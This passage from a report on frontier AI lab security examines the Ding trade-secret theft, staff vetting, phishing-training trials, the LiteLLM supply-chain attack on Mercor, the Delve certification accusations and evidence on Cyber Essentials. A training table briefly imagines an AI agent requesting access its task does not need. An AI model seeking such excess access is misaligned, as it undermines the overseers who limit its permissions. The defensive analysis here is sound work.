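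The delay in December mattered because Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after signing the statement saying he no longer had them, and less than two weeks before he resigned. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the trial evidence that showed this.

On 29 January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence suggested only "an intent to make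 money off the Chinese government".

The theft convictions stand for now, though Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count carried a maximum of ten years. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

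The dates in the indictment make it possible to check how various controls would have done.

| Control | Would it have caught or stopped Ding? |
|---|---|
| Background check at hiring | Probably not, since he began copying files three years later |
| Rescreening every 18 months | Probably not. The checks would have fallen in May 2022, just as he started, and November 2023, after most of the uploads |
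| Rescreening every 13 months | Possibly. A check in August 2022 would have come two months after the job offer, but he would have had to disclose it |
| Rules on second jobs | No. Google already banned conflicting work, and he hid it |
| Two-person approval for copying weights | No. He took documents that he was allowed to read |
| Limits on outgoing data | No. At 1 MB each, 1,000 PDFs come to 1 GB, which is one month's quota under RAND's suggestion for researchers |
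| A block on uploads to personal accounts | Very likely, for this route |
| A search of old logs after the first alert | Yes, up to three weeks earlier than Google found the uploads |
| An isolated network | Yes, because he could not have reached his personal account |

The controls that would have worked best are mostly technical, and the cheapest is reading the logs. Ding may have evaded software that tracks individual files by copying text into new notes, but Google still logged his uploads to an outside account. An investigator who searched a year or two of his activity before the interview on 8 December would have known that he was hiding something. Blocking uploads to personal accounts may be harder at Google than elsewhere, because its staff also use Google's cloud services at home.

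One case isn't enough to decide how labs should divide their budgets. Ding was fairly careless, and a thief who photographed a screen or memorised a design would have left much less evidence in the logs. Better vetting might matter more against thieves like that.

### What the state could add

*AI Security Priorities* argues for adapting government background checks to sensitive jobs at labs. Ordinary commercial checks cover criminal records and past employment, but not contact with foreign intelligence services or debts that would make someone easy to bribe. The paper also points out that companies need cleared staff to receive classified warnings about the states trying to break into them.

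The paper's best example is the North Korean operatives who have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Government records are useful for exposing false identities, although a lab could also catch many of these applicants by requiring them to meet in person. The paper also cites Ding's case, which is weaker support. No public evidence suggests that a government file would have flagged him in 2019, and the judge saw no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the state.

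The government could give lab staff full security clearances, or it could run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Selected checks seem more proportionate for most labs because they would bring fewer of the delays and restrictions of classified work. But if an agency reports a concern and will not explain it, the lab has to decide whether to reject someone on evidence that neither the lab nor the applicant can examine.

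In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their top ten for importance. They also warned that overly strict personnel rules can slow research, make a lab less attractive to talented people and leave it dependent on a few individuals.

**Privacy.** A lab that collected a Private SF-86 from every employee would have a detailed record of their debts, relatives and past mistakes, which a foreign intelligence service could use to pressure them. In 2015, the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Labs that have trouble keeping out state attackers should hesitate to build a smaller version of that database. They could collect less from SenL-1 staff, keep the forms on an isolated system, and delete most of the details after making a vetting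 decision.

Employment law also limits what labs can ask employees and what they can monitor. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and California gives employees rights over the data their employer holds about them. Federal disability law restricts questions about health, so a lab could not copy the mental health section of the government form unchanged.

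**Discrimination and foreign staff.** MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A lab that quietly excluded people with Chinese relatives would lose much of its talent and could well be breaking the law. US law bars discrimination by national origin. It also generally prevents employers from turning away permanent residents and refugees in favour of citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

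In April 2025, the judge in Ding's case raised a concern about bias, saying he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids unlawful discrimination by government vetting staff and requires them to treat people fairly. A lab should go beyond a written promise of fair treatment by giving reasons for rejections, allowing appeals, and having someone outside the security team compare rejection rates by nationality.

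Relatives abroad are still a security concern, because a state can threaten the family of a loyal employee. A lab can reduce this risk by ensuring that no single employee can give a foreign intelligence service what it wants. It can also limit the number of people who need intensive vetting. RAND's SL3 already allows no more than 20 people to make full copies of the weights, and a lab could investigate 20 people thoroughly and fairly at a cost per person that would be prohibitive for 5,000.

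### Training by role

A colleague also helped Ding by scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. A background check would be unlikely to predict such a favour, but training might have prevented it, especially if it had used a similar example and explained why lending a badge matters.

NIST SP 800-53 has separate controls for general and specialised training. AT-2, the general control, covers everyone who uses a system, including executives and contractors. It requires the organisation to train them when they join and at intervals the organisation chooses, to update the material, and to include lessons from past security failures. All three NIST baselines require training on the signs of an insider threat, and the moderate and high baselines add training on social engineering.

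AT-3 requires people with particular security duties to complete relevant training before they get access or start the work, and again at intervals. As with dual authorisation, the organisation sets the details, here the roles and the intervals. A lab could therefore satisfy the control by naming only its system administrators, without giving the staff who look after model weights any training on protecting them.

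NIST SP 800-50 Rev. 1, *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (Merritt, Hansche and colleagues, 2024), describes how to run a staff training programme as a cycle: plan the programme, work out what different groups need to learn, deliver the training, then assess and improve it. The guide is useful for organising a programme, but it was written for organisations in general and has no curriculum for AI labs.

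The labs' own documents contain little about security training. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required periodic training for all employees, on topics such as secure passwords and system configuration. RAND includes security training for new staff at SL1, and the SL5 draft has no training controls yet. No lab, standards body or research institute seems to have published a detailed set of training tiers for AI lab staff. The SenL framework would be a natural basis for one, since it already sorts positions by access.

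A lab that took AT-3 seriously might start with exercises like these:

| Role | Situation to practise |
|---|---|
| Weight custodian | An executive urgently asks for a copy without the second approval |
| Researcher | A friendly stranger at a conference asks which training methods failed |
| Help-desk worker | A caller claims to have lost their login key and wants a reset |
| Recruiter | A remote applicant's face, voice and documents do not quite match |
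| Supervisor of AI agents | An agent asks for access that its task does not need |

These examples are only illustrations, and nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises prevent thefts at labs. The conference exercise may be the most valuable, because RAND's experts thought staff who talk too much were easy to exploit.

### Trials of phishing training

Researchers know much more about training people to spot phishing, meaning messages that trick them into giving away passwords or running malicious software. Companies often combine a yearly course with simulated attacks. An employee who clicks on a fake phishing email lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method called embedded training.

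In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested a yearly security course and training given to employees who clicked on simulated phishing emails. They randomly divided more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health into groups and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Those who clicked received different kinds of training or none, depending on their group. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently someone had completed the yearly course made no significant difference to how often they failed.

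The content of the phishing message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for one about the holiday policy. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but completion could not be randomly assigned, and people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway.

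In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. Employees who were shown a training page after clicking on a simulated phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the page made them feel the company was protecting them. Simple warnings on suspicious emails did help.

A later ETH Zurich study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the test. The benefit came mostly from the reminder that phishing exists. Few employees read the lesson, and rewards for good behaviour did not help. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing mainly because they are not paying attention, even when they know the warning signs.

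In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), Rozema and Davis repeated the exercise with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. Training had no significant effect on how often people clicked on the messages or reported them. The click rate rose from 7% for easy messages to 15% for hard ones, as rated on a NIST scale.

Reviews that pool many studies are more favourable. *How Effective Are Social Engineering Interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 19 experiments with a total of 23,146 participants. Some interventions worked very well and others had no effect, with intensive and narrowly focused ones doing best. The meta-analysis *Assessing the Effect of Cybersecurity Training on End-Users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2025) also found an overall benefit, though the effect was larger on knowledge and attitudes than on behaviour.

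Differences in how the studies were run help reconcile the two sets of results. Many of the pooled studies tested people soon after a lesson, who knew they were in a study, and some measured what people knew instead of what they did. An employee can score full marks on a quiz and still click on a well-timed phishing message between meetings. The workplace trials tested cheap training that people mostly skipped, so they don't show that an hour of supervised practice would fail. Small studies are also more likely to be published if their results are positive.

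The workplace trials are the better guide for a lab because they measured behaviour in real inboxes over several months. Their results transfer imperfectly, since lab engineers may know more about computers than hospital staff but also face better attackers. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on personalised phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for a generic message. The study had only 101 participants, but AI models have improved a great deal since then.

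Small improvements also do little when an attacker needs only one success. If a state sends a phishing message to 100 employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, at least one will almost certainly click. If training cuts each employee's chance to 8.3%, the improvement measured in San Diego, the probability of at least one click is still above 99.9%. With only 20 recipients, it falls from 88% to 82%.

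### Login keys and staff reports

A lab can make many clicks on phishing links harmless by giving staff phishing-resistant login keys. A key is a small device, or a protected part of a phone or laptop, that holds a secret for each website. When an employee logs in, the browser passes the site's address to the key, which signs a reply valid only for that address. An employee fooled by a fake login page therefore has nothing useful to give the attacker, whereas a six-digit code typed into the same page would let the attacker in.

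The evidence for security keys is fairly strong. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. In a 2019 study, Google and academic researchers found that codes sent by text message stopped 76% of targeted attacks, while no account that relied only on security keys was compromised in such an attack.

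In 2022, the same group of attackers sent fake login pages to staff at the internet companies Twilio and Cloudflare. The attackers got into Twilio's systems. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but Cloudflare required hardware keys, so the attackers could not log in with the passwords alone. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, and much of it comes from companies describing their own success. But the way hardware keys block this kind of attack is well understood and does not depend on staff paying attention.

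Hardware keys protect accounts only if the lab also stops attackers from bypassing them. RAND expects these keys from SL2 upward, but an attacker can still persuade the help desk to register a new one, or target a contractor whose account accepts text-message codes. Keys don't stop malicious attachments or the theft of a logged-in session. Ding would also have passed every login check, because he was using his own account.

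Staff reports help with some of the attacks that keys miss. At the company in the 2022 ETH Zurich study, employees kept using a button to report suspicious emails for all 15 months, and about a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes. In 36–55% of the campaigns in Rozema and Davis's trial, somebody reported the message before anyone clicked. A security team that reacts quickly can delete the message from everyone else's inbox. This works well against a message sent to hundreds of people but protects much less when a state writes to one carefully chosen researcher.

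## The Mercor breach and supplier certificates

Login keys and training protect a lab's own staff, but suppliers also hold some of its secrets. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce and grade material for training AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor's systems through a free software library called LiteLLM. The start-up behind LiteLLM had used Delve, a compliance company, for its security certifications. An anonymous writer had just accused Delve of faking such work.

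### How the attackers reached Mercor

LiteLLM lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Its developers publish new versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how they think the attackers took over that process. They run LiteLLM as its chief executive and chief technology officer. Together with what Mercor has disclosed, their account gives this sequence:

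1. Attackers put malicious code into Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without fixing which version it would accept.
2. The build system kept LiteLLM's publishing credentials where the scanner could read them, and the malicious scanner stole them.
3. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. They never touched the main public source code, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.
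4. The new versions searched each machine that ran them for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent these to the attackers.
5. Mercor was running an infected version, and the attackers got into some of its systems.

Version 1.82.8 was the more dangerous of the two because it included a file that Python runs every time it starts, whether or not anyone uses LiteLLM.

The first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, while Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the attack that day, put the exposure at "just a few hours". LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library before 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the files, to check their machines. This longer window is safer to use. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack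 to PyPI, describes it in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

LiteLLM normally gets millions of downloads a day, according to the security firm Snyk, quoted in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). At two million a day, users would download about 56,000 copies in 40 minutes, though many of those would be older versions they had specifically requested.

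Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors filed with the state of Massachusetts, dates the attackers' access to 24 to 30 March. The letter wrongly calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy. According to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), the attackers reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives staff remote access to a company's network. Hartman also describes findings by the security firm Wiz that the group behind the LiteLLM attack tests stolen credentials automatically and starts exploring cloud accounts within 24 hours.

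Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but the attackers had up to six days. LiteLLM advised replacing every credential on an affected machine immediately. If Mercor had done so on the first day, it might have kept the attackers out or at least cut the theft short.

### What they took

Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March and published the results of its investigation on 25 June. A group using the name of an older extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed a much larger theft than Mercor has acknowledged.

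| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by the attackers or in unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The attackers downloaded data, but Mercor gives no amount | About 4 terabytes |
| Contractors | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million people | A 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents such as passports |
| Source code | Not mentioned in its notices | 939 GB |
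| Customers | "Very limited" impact | Training datasets and details of secret AI projects |
| Employees | No data affected | No separate claim |

Lapsus$ probably had some real data, because it published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The 4-terabyte total remains unverified but is at least physically plausible. Copying that much data in six days takes an average of about 62 megabits per second, and a company that stores thousands of video interviews might not notice the extra traffic.

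Mercor's "very limited subset" could still be many people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action affecting more than 40,000 people, which would be only 0.8% of Mercor's nearly five million experts. Contractors didn't get letters telling them which of their data had been stolen until late June, almost three months after the attackers lost access.

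It is unclear who carried out the theft. Nolan attributes the malicious LiteLLM code to a group called TeamPCP, which researchers think has begun working with Lapsus$. But several criminal groups now use the Lapsus$ name, and researchers dispute Lapsus$'s link to the breach, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*.

Instructions and grading guides may have been the most valuable material to the labs. A guide to scoring legal answers would show a competitor which skills a lab is trying to improve and how it measures them. Mercor says it gave each customer findings about that customer's data, so the labs may know much more than the public about what the attackers saw.

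### How the labs responded

By 4 April, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, describes the pause as indefinite. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic also investigated.

Reports disagree about whether Meta has left for good. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship, while Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting from July, still describes the relationship as indefinitely suspended. OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor (2026) wrote in its June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. This seems to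 conflict with both accounts of Meta, unless Meta had quietly returned or Mercor does not count it as a frontier lab.

The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's business. In July, its chief executive said that annualised revenue had doubled to $2 billion in four months, although contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what customers pay. Mercor was also discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice its October 2025 valuation (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The labs that stayed may have seen good evidence that their data was safe, or they may have had no quick replacement for Mercor's experts. Either way, suppliers have little reason to think that they would lose most of their customers after a breach.

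Contractors had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by late April, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. One of the federal cases, *Ananthula v. Mercor.io*, accuses the company of negligence and of failing to take reasonable security measures, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm seeking affected people. Some of the suits also object to how Mercor monitored contractors and used their recorded interviews to train AI. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

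### The accusations against Delve

Delve sold software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar audits. Getting a SOC 2 report normally takes six to twelve months, and Delve promised one in days. An anonymous writer or group called DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, argued that the company achieved this speed by cheating. The article was online by 19 March, five days before the attack on LiteLLM. It made four main accusations:

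- Delve produced fake evidence that customers had security controls.
- It wrote the auditors' conclusions for them.
- Its supposedly American auditors were Indian firms that approved reports without proper checks.
- It told customers they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements.

Of the 494 leaked reports, 493 were almost identical and shared the same typing error, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Its chief executive called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further evidence.

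Delve's reply is partly persuasive, because honest SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording and a shared typing error shows only that they came from the same template. But a shared template wouldn't justify the second accusation, that Delve wrote the conclusions in advance. An auditor has to reach a conclusion after testing the controls, so if Delve did this, the reports were worthless as independent evidence, even for customers with excellent security. The leaked messages and the video would be more direct evidence of this than the matching text, but settling the question would take the auditors' working papers or sworn testimony.

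The start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, several customers announced they were moving to competitors, and a class action followed. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable themselves.

The professional bodies with power over these certificates supervise auditors, not software companies such as Delve. In the United States, state boards license the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports and can discipline them, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants runs a system in which firms review each other's work. For ISO/IEC 27001, accreditation bodies can suspend or withdraw a certification firm's accreditation. A lab can look up the accounting firm's licence and check that an accredited body issued the ISO certificate. These checks take a few minutes and would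 catch an unlicensed auditor, but not a licensed one who signs reports without checking them properly.

The public evidence does not prove that LiteLLM's own certificates were unsound, since the accusations concern Delve's general practices. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page now lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report. A customer should ask who signed the report and what period it covers.

### Would a sound certificate have covered the failure?

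A slow, honest audit of LiteLLM in 2025 would have covered areas close to what went wrong. The SOC 2 security criteria deal with access to systems, changes to software and risks from vendors. The ISO/IEC 27001 annex has controls on supplier software and on separating development, testing and production.

These requirements are broad, however, and neither scheme specifically requires a company to pin its security scanner to one version or to use publishing credentials that expire within minutes. LiteLLM could have shown an auditor that it restricted who could release software, stored its credentials in the build system's settings and scanned its code for flaws. Many auditors would have accepted that evidence, and running Trivy might have counted in LiteLLM's favour.

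Scope is another problem, because an honest report on the cloud service LiteLLM sells could have left out the free PyPI package that the attackers targeted. The attack did not affect users of the cloud service. A sound certificate would have been better evidence that LiteLLM was well run, but it probably would not have prevented this attack.

### Controls at each link

Several fairly cheap controls would have done more than the certificate.

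| Control | Who would apply it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version of the scanner | LiteLLM | Keeps the malicious Trivy out of the build system |
| Expiring publishing credentials, kept away from the scanner | LiteLLM | Leaves the malicious scanner with nothing useful to steal |
| Fixed version of LiteLLM | Mercor | Keeps both malicious versions out |
| Waiting period before updates | Mercor | Works here, even if it is only a day |
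| Immediate replacement of credentials | Mercor | Prevents or shortens the theft |
| Less stored data | Mercor and the labs | Leaves less to steal |
| Flow-down | The labs | Little, unless it reaches Mercor's engineering practices |
| Continuous assessment | The labs | Little, unless it covers how suppliers build and install software |

"Pinning" a version means a machine installs only the release its owner has chosen. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running its gateway, pins its dependencies, and people who used the image escaped the attack. The strongest form of pinning uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If an attacker replaces the file behind a version number, the altered file will have a different hash and the machine will reject it.

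Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review and approve updates regularly. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to wait for a set period before adopting new versions of the software LiteLLM depends on. A day's wait would have protected Mercor in March, but it would not have helped against the xz backdoor, which stayed in public releases for about five weeks. Waiting works partly because other people install the update first and find the problem.

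PyPI has required two-factor login since 2024, but an attacker with a stolen publishing token doesn't need the second factor. Under PyPI's newer system, Trusted Publishing, a project registers a specific build process, and PyPI gives that process a token that lasts 15 minutes. LiteLLM is adopting this system and will run its scanner and its release step in separate environments. The separation matters as much as the short token lifetime, because a malicious scanner inside the release step could use the token before it expired.

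State hackers appear to exploit the same weakness. On 30 and 31 March, attackers used a maintainer's long-lived token to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. Hartman reports that Google and Elastic attributed the attack to suspected North Korean hackers. A lab worried about state attackers has good reason to ask its software suppliers how they store their publishing credentials.

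Holding less data is the one control that may actually have helped the labs, though it would not have kept the attackers out. Mercor says the impact on customers was small because many customers have contractors work on the customer's own platform. If the attackers' figures are right, interviews and identity documents made up about three-quarters of what they took. Mercor could have deleted passport images after confirming each person's identity, and interviews after making a hiring decision.

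Moving the work onto a lab's platform creates a different risk, because thousands of outside contractors get accounts on the lab's systems. Anthropic had a similar problem when contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to its models. A lab would need to isolate the contractors' platform from its research network and show each person only their assigned tasks.

The SL5 draft calls for both flow-down and continuous assessment, but these were hard to apply to this supply chain. OpenAI can put security terms in its contract with Mercor, but Mercor may have no contract with the developers of a free library, and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty. It would be more useful for OpenAI to require Mercor to pin its software versions, keep a list of every package it uses, and quickly report any that turn out to be malicious.

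Most continuous assessment services scan a supplier's public websites and servers, so they would not have found an unpinned scanner inside LiteLLM's build system. A more attentive lab could have noticed DeepDelver's article on 19 March and asked which of its suppliers depended on Delve's customers. It would have had five days to find out that Mercor used LiteLLM, and it could not have worked out which version to avoid from doubts about a certificate.

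### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST, an American certification body best known in health care, introduced a security certification for AI systems in late 2024. It adds as many as 44 AI-specific requirements, depending on the system, to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. The requirements cover subjects such as poisoned training data, access to models, filtering of inputs and outputs, and checks on AI suppliers. An outside assessor tests the controls, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate.

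That central review is an advantage over SOC 2, which has no equivalent. Someone at HITRUST who sees every assessment has a decent chance of noticing 493 near-identical ones. The system still depends on assessors to collect evidence honestly, and the companies they assess pay them.

The AI-specific requirements would probably have made little difference to the Mercor breach. They are meant for companies that build or deploy AI systems, so they might cover Mercor's AI interviewer, but the labs' exposure came mainly from ordinary messages and files. The attackers also used ordinary methods, with a stolen publishing credential at one company and stolen logins at the next.

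HITRUST's general assessment might have helped more. After the breach, Mercor reported that it had audited its outside software, begun replacing credentials regularly, tightened its network controls and added round-the-clock monitoring. A demanding assessor might have pushed for some of these changes a year earlier. Better monitoring could have shortened the attackers' six days inside. But LiteLLM would still have published the malicious versions, and Mercor, even with a valid certificate, could have installed one within minutes.

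## Whether certification reduces breaches

Mercor's breach alone can't show whether certified organisations are generally safer. Two government schemes offer a broader test. Cyber Essentials is a basic British certificate that many small organisations hold. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the American scheme for defence contractors.

### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

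The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 and soon required it for certain central government contracts. *How do you become cyber certified*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists the scheme's five controls.

| Control | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | Blocks incoming connections that it does not need |
| Secure configuration | Removes default passwords, unused accounts and unused software |
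| User access control | Gives people only the access they need, with strong logins |
| Malware protection | Blocks malicious programs, or allows only approved ones |
| Security updates | Installs fixes for serious flaws within 14 days |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which oversees the scheme, designed it to stop attacks from the internet by people using publicly known tools. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, outside advisers suggested many more controls, but each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for organisations. The five controls do little to protect against dishonest employees or malicious code from a trusted supplier, or to limit outgoing data. These gaps matter a great deal to a frontier AI lab.

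The scheme has two tiers with the same five controls. For the basic tier, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own systems, and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also checks a sample of the organisation's systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* explains. Suppose a manager forgets about an old server in a branch office and answers that the company installs every serious fix within 14 days. A reviewer would have no reason to doubt the answer, but a tester who scanned the server would find the missing fixes. Organisations renew both certificates every year.

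### Known attacks in the Lancaster test

The best evidence that the controls themselves work comes from a Lancaster University project that began in 2015. The researchers took 200 known software vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed whether the five controls would mitigate each one in the networks of small and medium-sized firms. The controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities, and without them none was mitigated. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the controls work well against remote attacks with commodity tools.

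The result is useful but slightly overstates how well the controls work. Makers usually release a fix for a flaw soon after it becomes public, so a firm that installs updates promptly will be safe from most known flaws almost by definition. The researchers also assumed that the controls were in place, which is what a certificate is supposed to establish. In the self-assessed tier, whether it does so depends on the accuracy of the firm's answers.

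Certified organisations do get breached. Cooper (2023), in *Mind the security gap*, a master's dissertation at the University of Strathclyde, points to high-profile compromises at British organisations that held the certificate at the time. Cooper asks whether the controls, their detailed requirements or the choice of systems to certify were to blame. The scheme could still be working well despite a handful of such cases, because nobody hears about the attacks it stopped. To measure its effect, researchers have to compare breach rates between certified and uncertified organisations.

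### The 92% figure and the selection problem

In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister said that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. There seems to be no public account of how the insurers compared the two groups.

Organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do were probably more careful to begin with, so a raw comparison can overstate the effect of certification. Suppose that 4% of uncertified firms and 1% of certified firms make an insurance claim each year, a gap of 75%. If the certified firms would have claimed at a rate of only 2% without the scheme, because they already had competent IT staff, then certification reduced their claims by 50%.

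| Group of 1,000 firms | Claims in a year |
|---|---|
| Uncertified firms | 40 |
| Certified firms, had they not certified | 20 |
| Certified firms, as they are | 10 |

The certificate prevented 10 of the 20 claims these firms would otherwise have made, a 50% reduction. The other 20 claims in the gap come from differences between the firms. An insurer can observe only the top and bottom rows. The middle row is hypothetical, so it has to be estimated.

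The same arithmetic applies to the 92% figure, which could be the same whether certification prevents many claims or none. If uncertified firms have a claim rate of 4%, certified firms have a rate of 0.32%. If the certified firms' rate would have been 2% without certification, then certification reduced claims by 84%. If it would have been 0.5%, the reduction was 36%, and if it would have been 0.32%, certification had no effect.

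Selection is likely to be strong, because certified организations are not typical firms. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* counted about 27,000 certified organisations in the year to May 2023, in a country with roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees. It also found that 23% of the scheme's users had taken up ISO/IEC 27001, a far more demanding standard.

British organisations with a turnover below £20 million get cyber insurance with the certificate if they certify the whole organisation. Firms insured this way may forget they have a policy and never claim on it, unlike firms that bought one. If the insurers' data includes these bundled policies, part of the 92% could come from firms forgetting to claim.

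The minister's "proof" is at best an upper-end estimate, but the scheme may still be good value. Even a 36% reduction would be excellent for a cheap certificate, and the Lancaster test gives a plausible reason to expect some effect.

### What the government's evaluation measured

On the day of the speech, the UK government also published an independent study, the *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*. The evaluators surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. They also held 33 in-depth interviews and wrote three case studies. Among the users, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 80% thought the controls reduced their own risks.

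With 606 responses, sampling error on the 82% is only about three percentage points. The larger problem is that the figure measures confidence in certification rather than the protection it provides. People who have spent money on a certificate have some reason to believe in it, and most of them could not know how many attacks it had stopped. Counting lapsed and current certificates together would also make it harder to compare outcomes for the two groups.

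The survey was also too small to measure the effect on serious incidents reliably. If 4% of the never-certified organisations and 2% of the users had a serious incident each year, the evaluators would expect about 21 cases in the first group and 12 in the second. A difference that large would be statistically significant only about half the time, even before correcting for selection.

According to NCSC's answers to common questions, one of Britain's largest wealth managers asked more than 2,800 independent firms in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked all its partners, careful firms could not simply select themselves into the certified group. But without a similar network that wasn't asked to certify, nobody can tell how much incidents would have fallen anyway. The company may also have given its partners other help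 at the same time, or acted after an unusually bad year.

### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting self-reports

The Pentagon has for years required defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. For a long time it largely relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied.

In 2019, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors in a small, non-random sample had not consistently met the requirements. Some lacked multifactor login or strong passwords, and some had not fixed known vulnerabilities. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes CMMC as the Pentagon's response. In 2023, the Inspector General reported similar weaknesses recurring across five audits. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors,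 also says that contractors misreported their compliance, though it has an interest in keeping the assessments.

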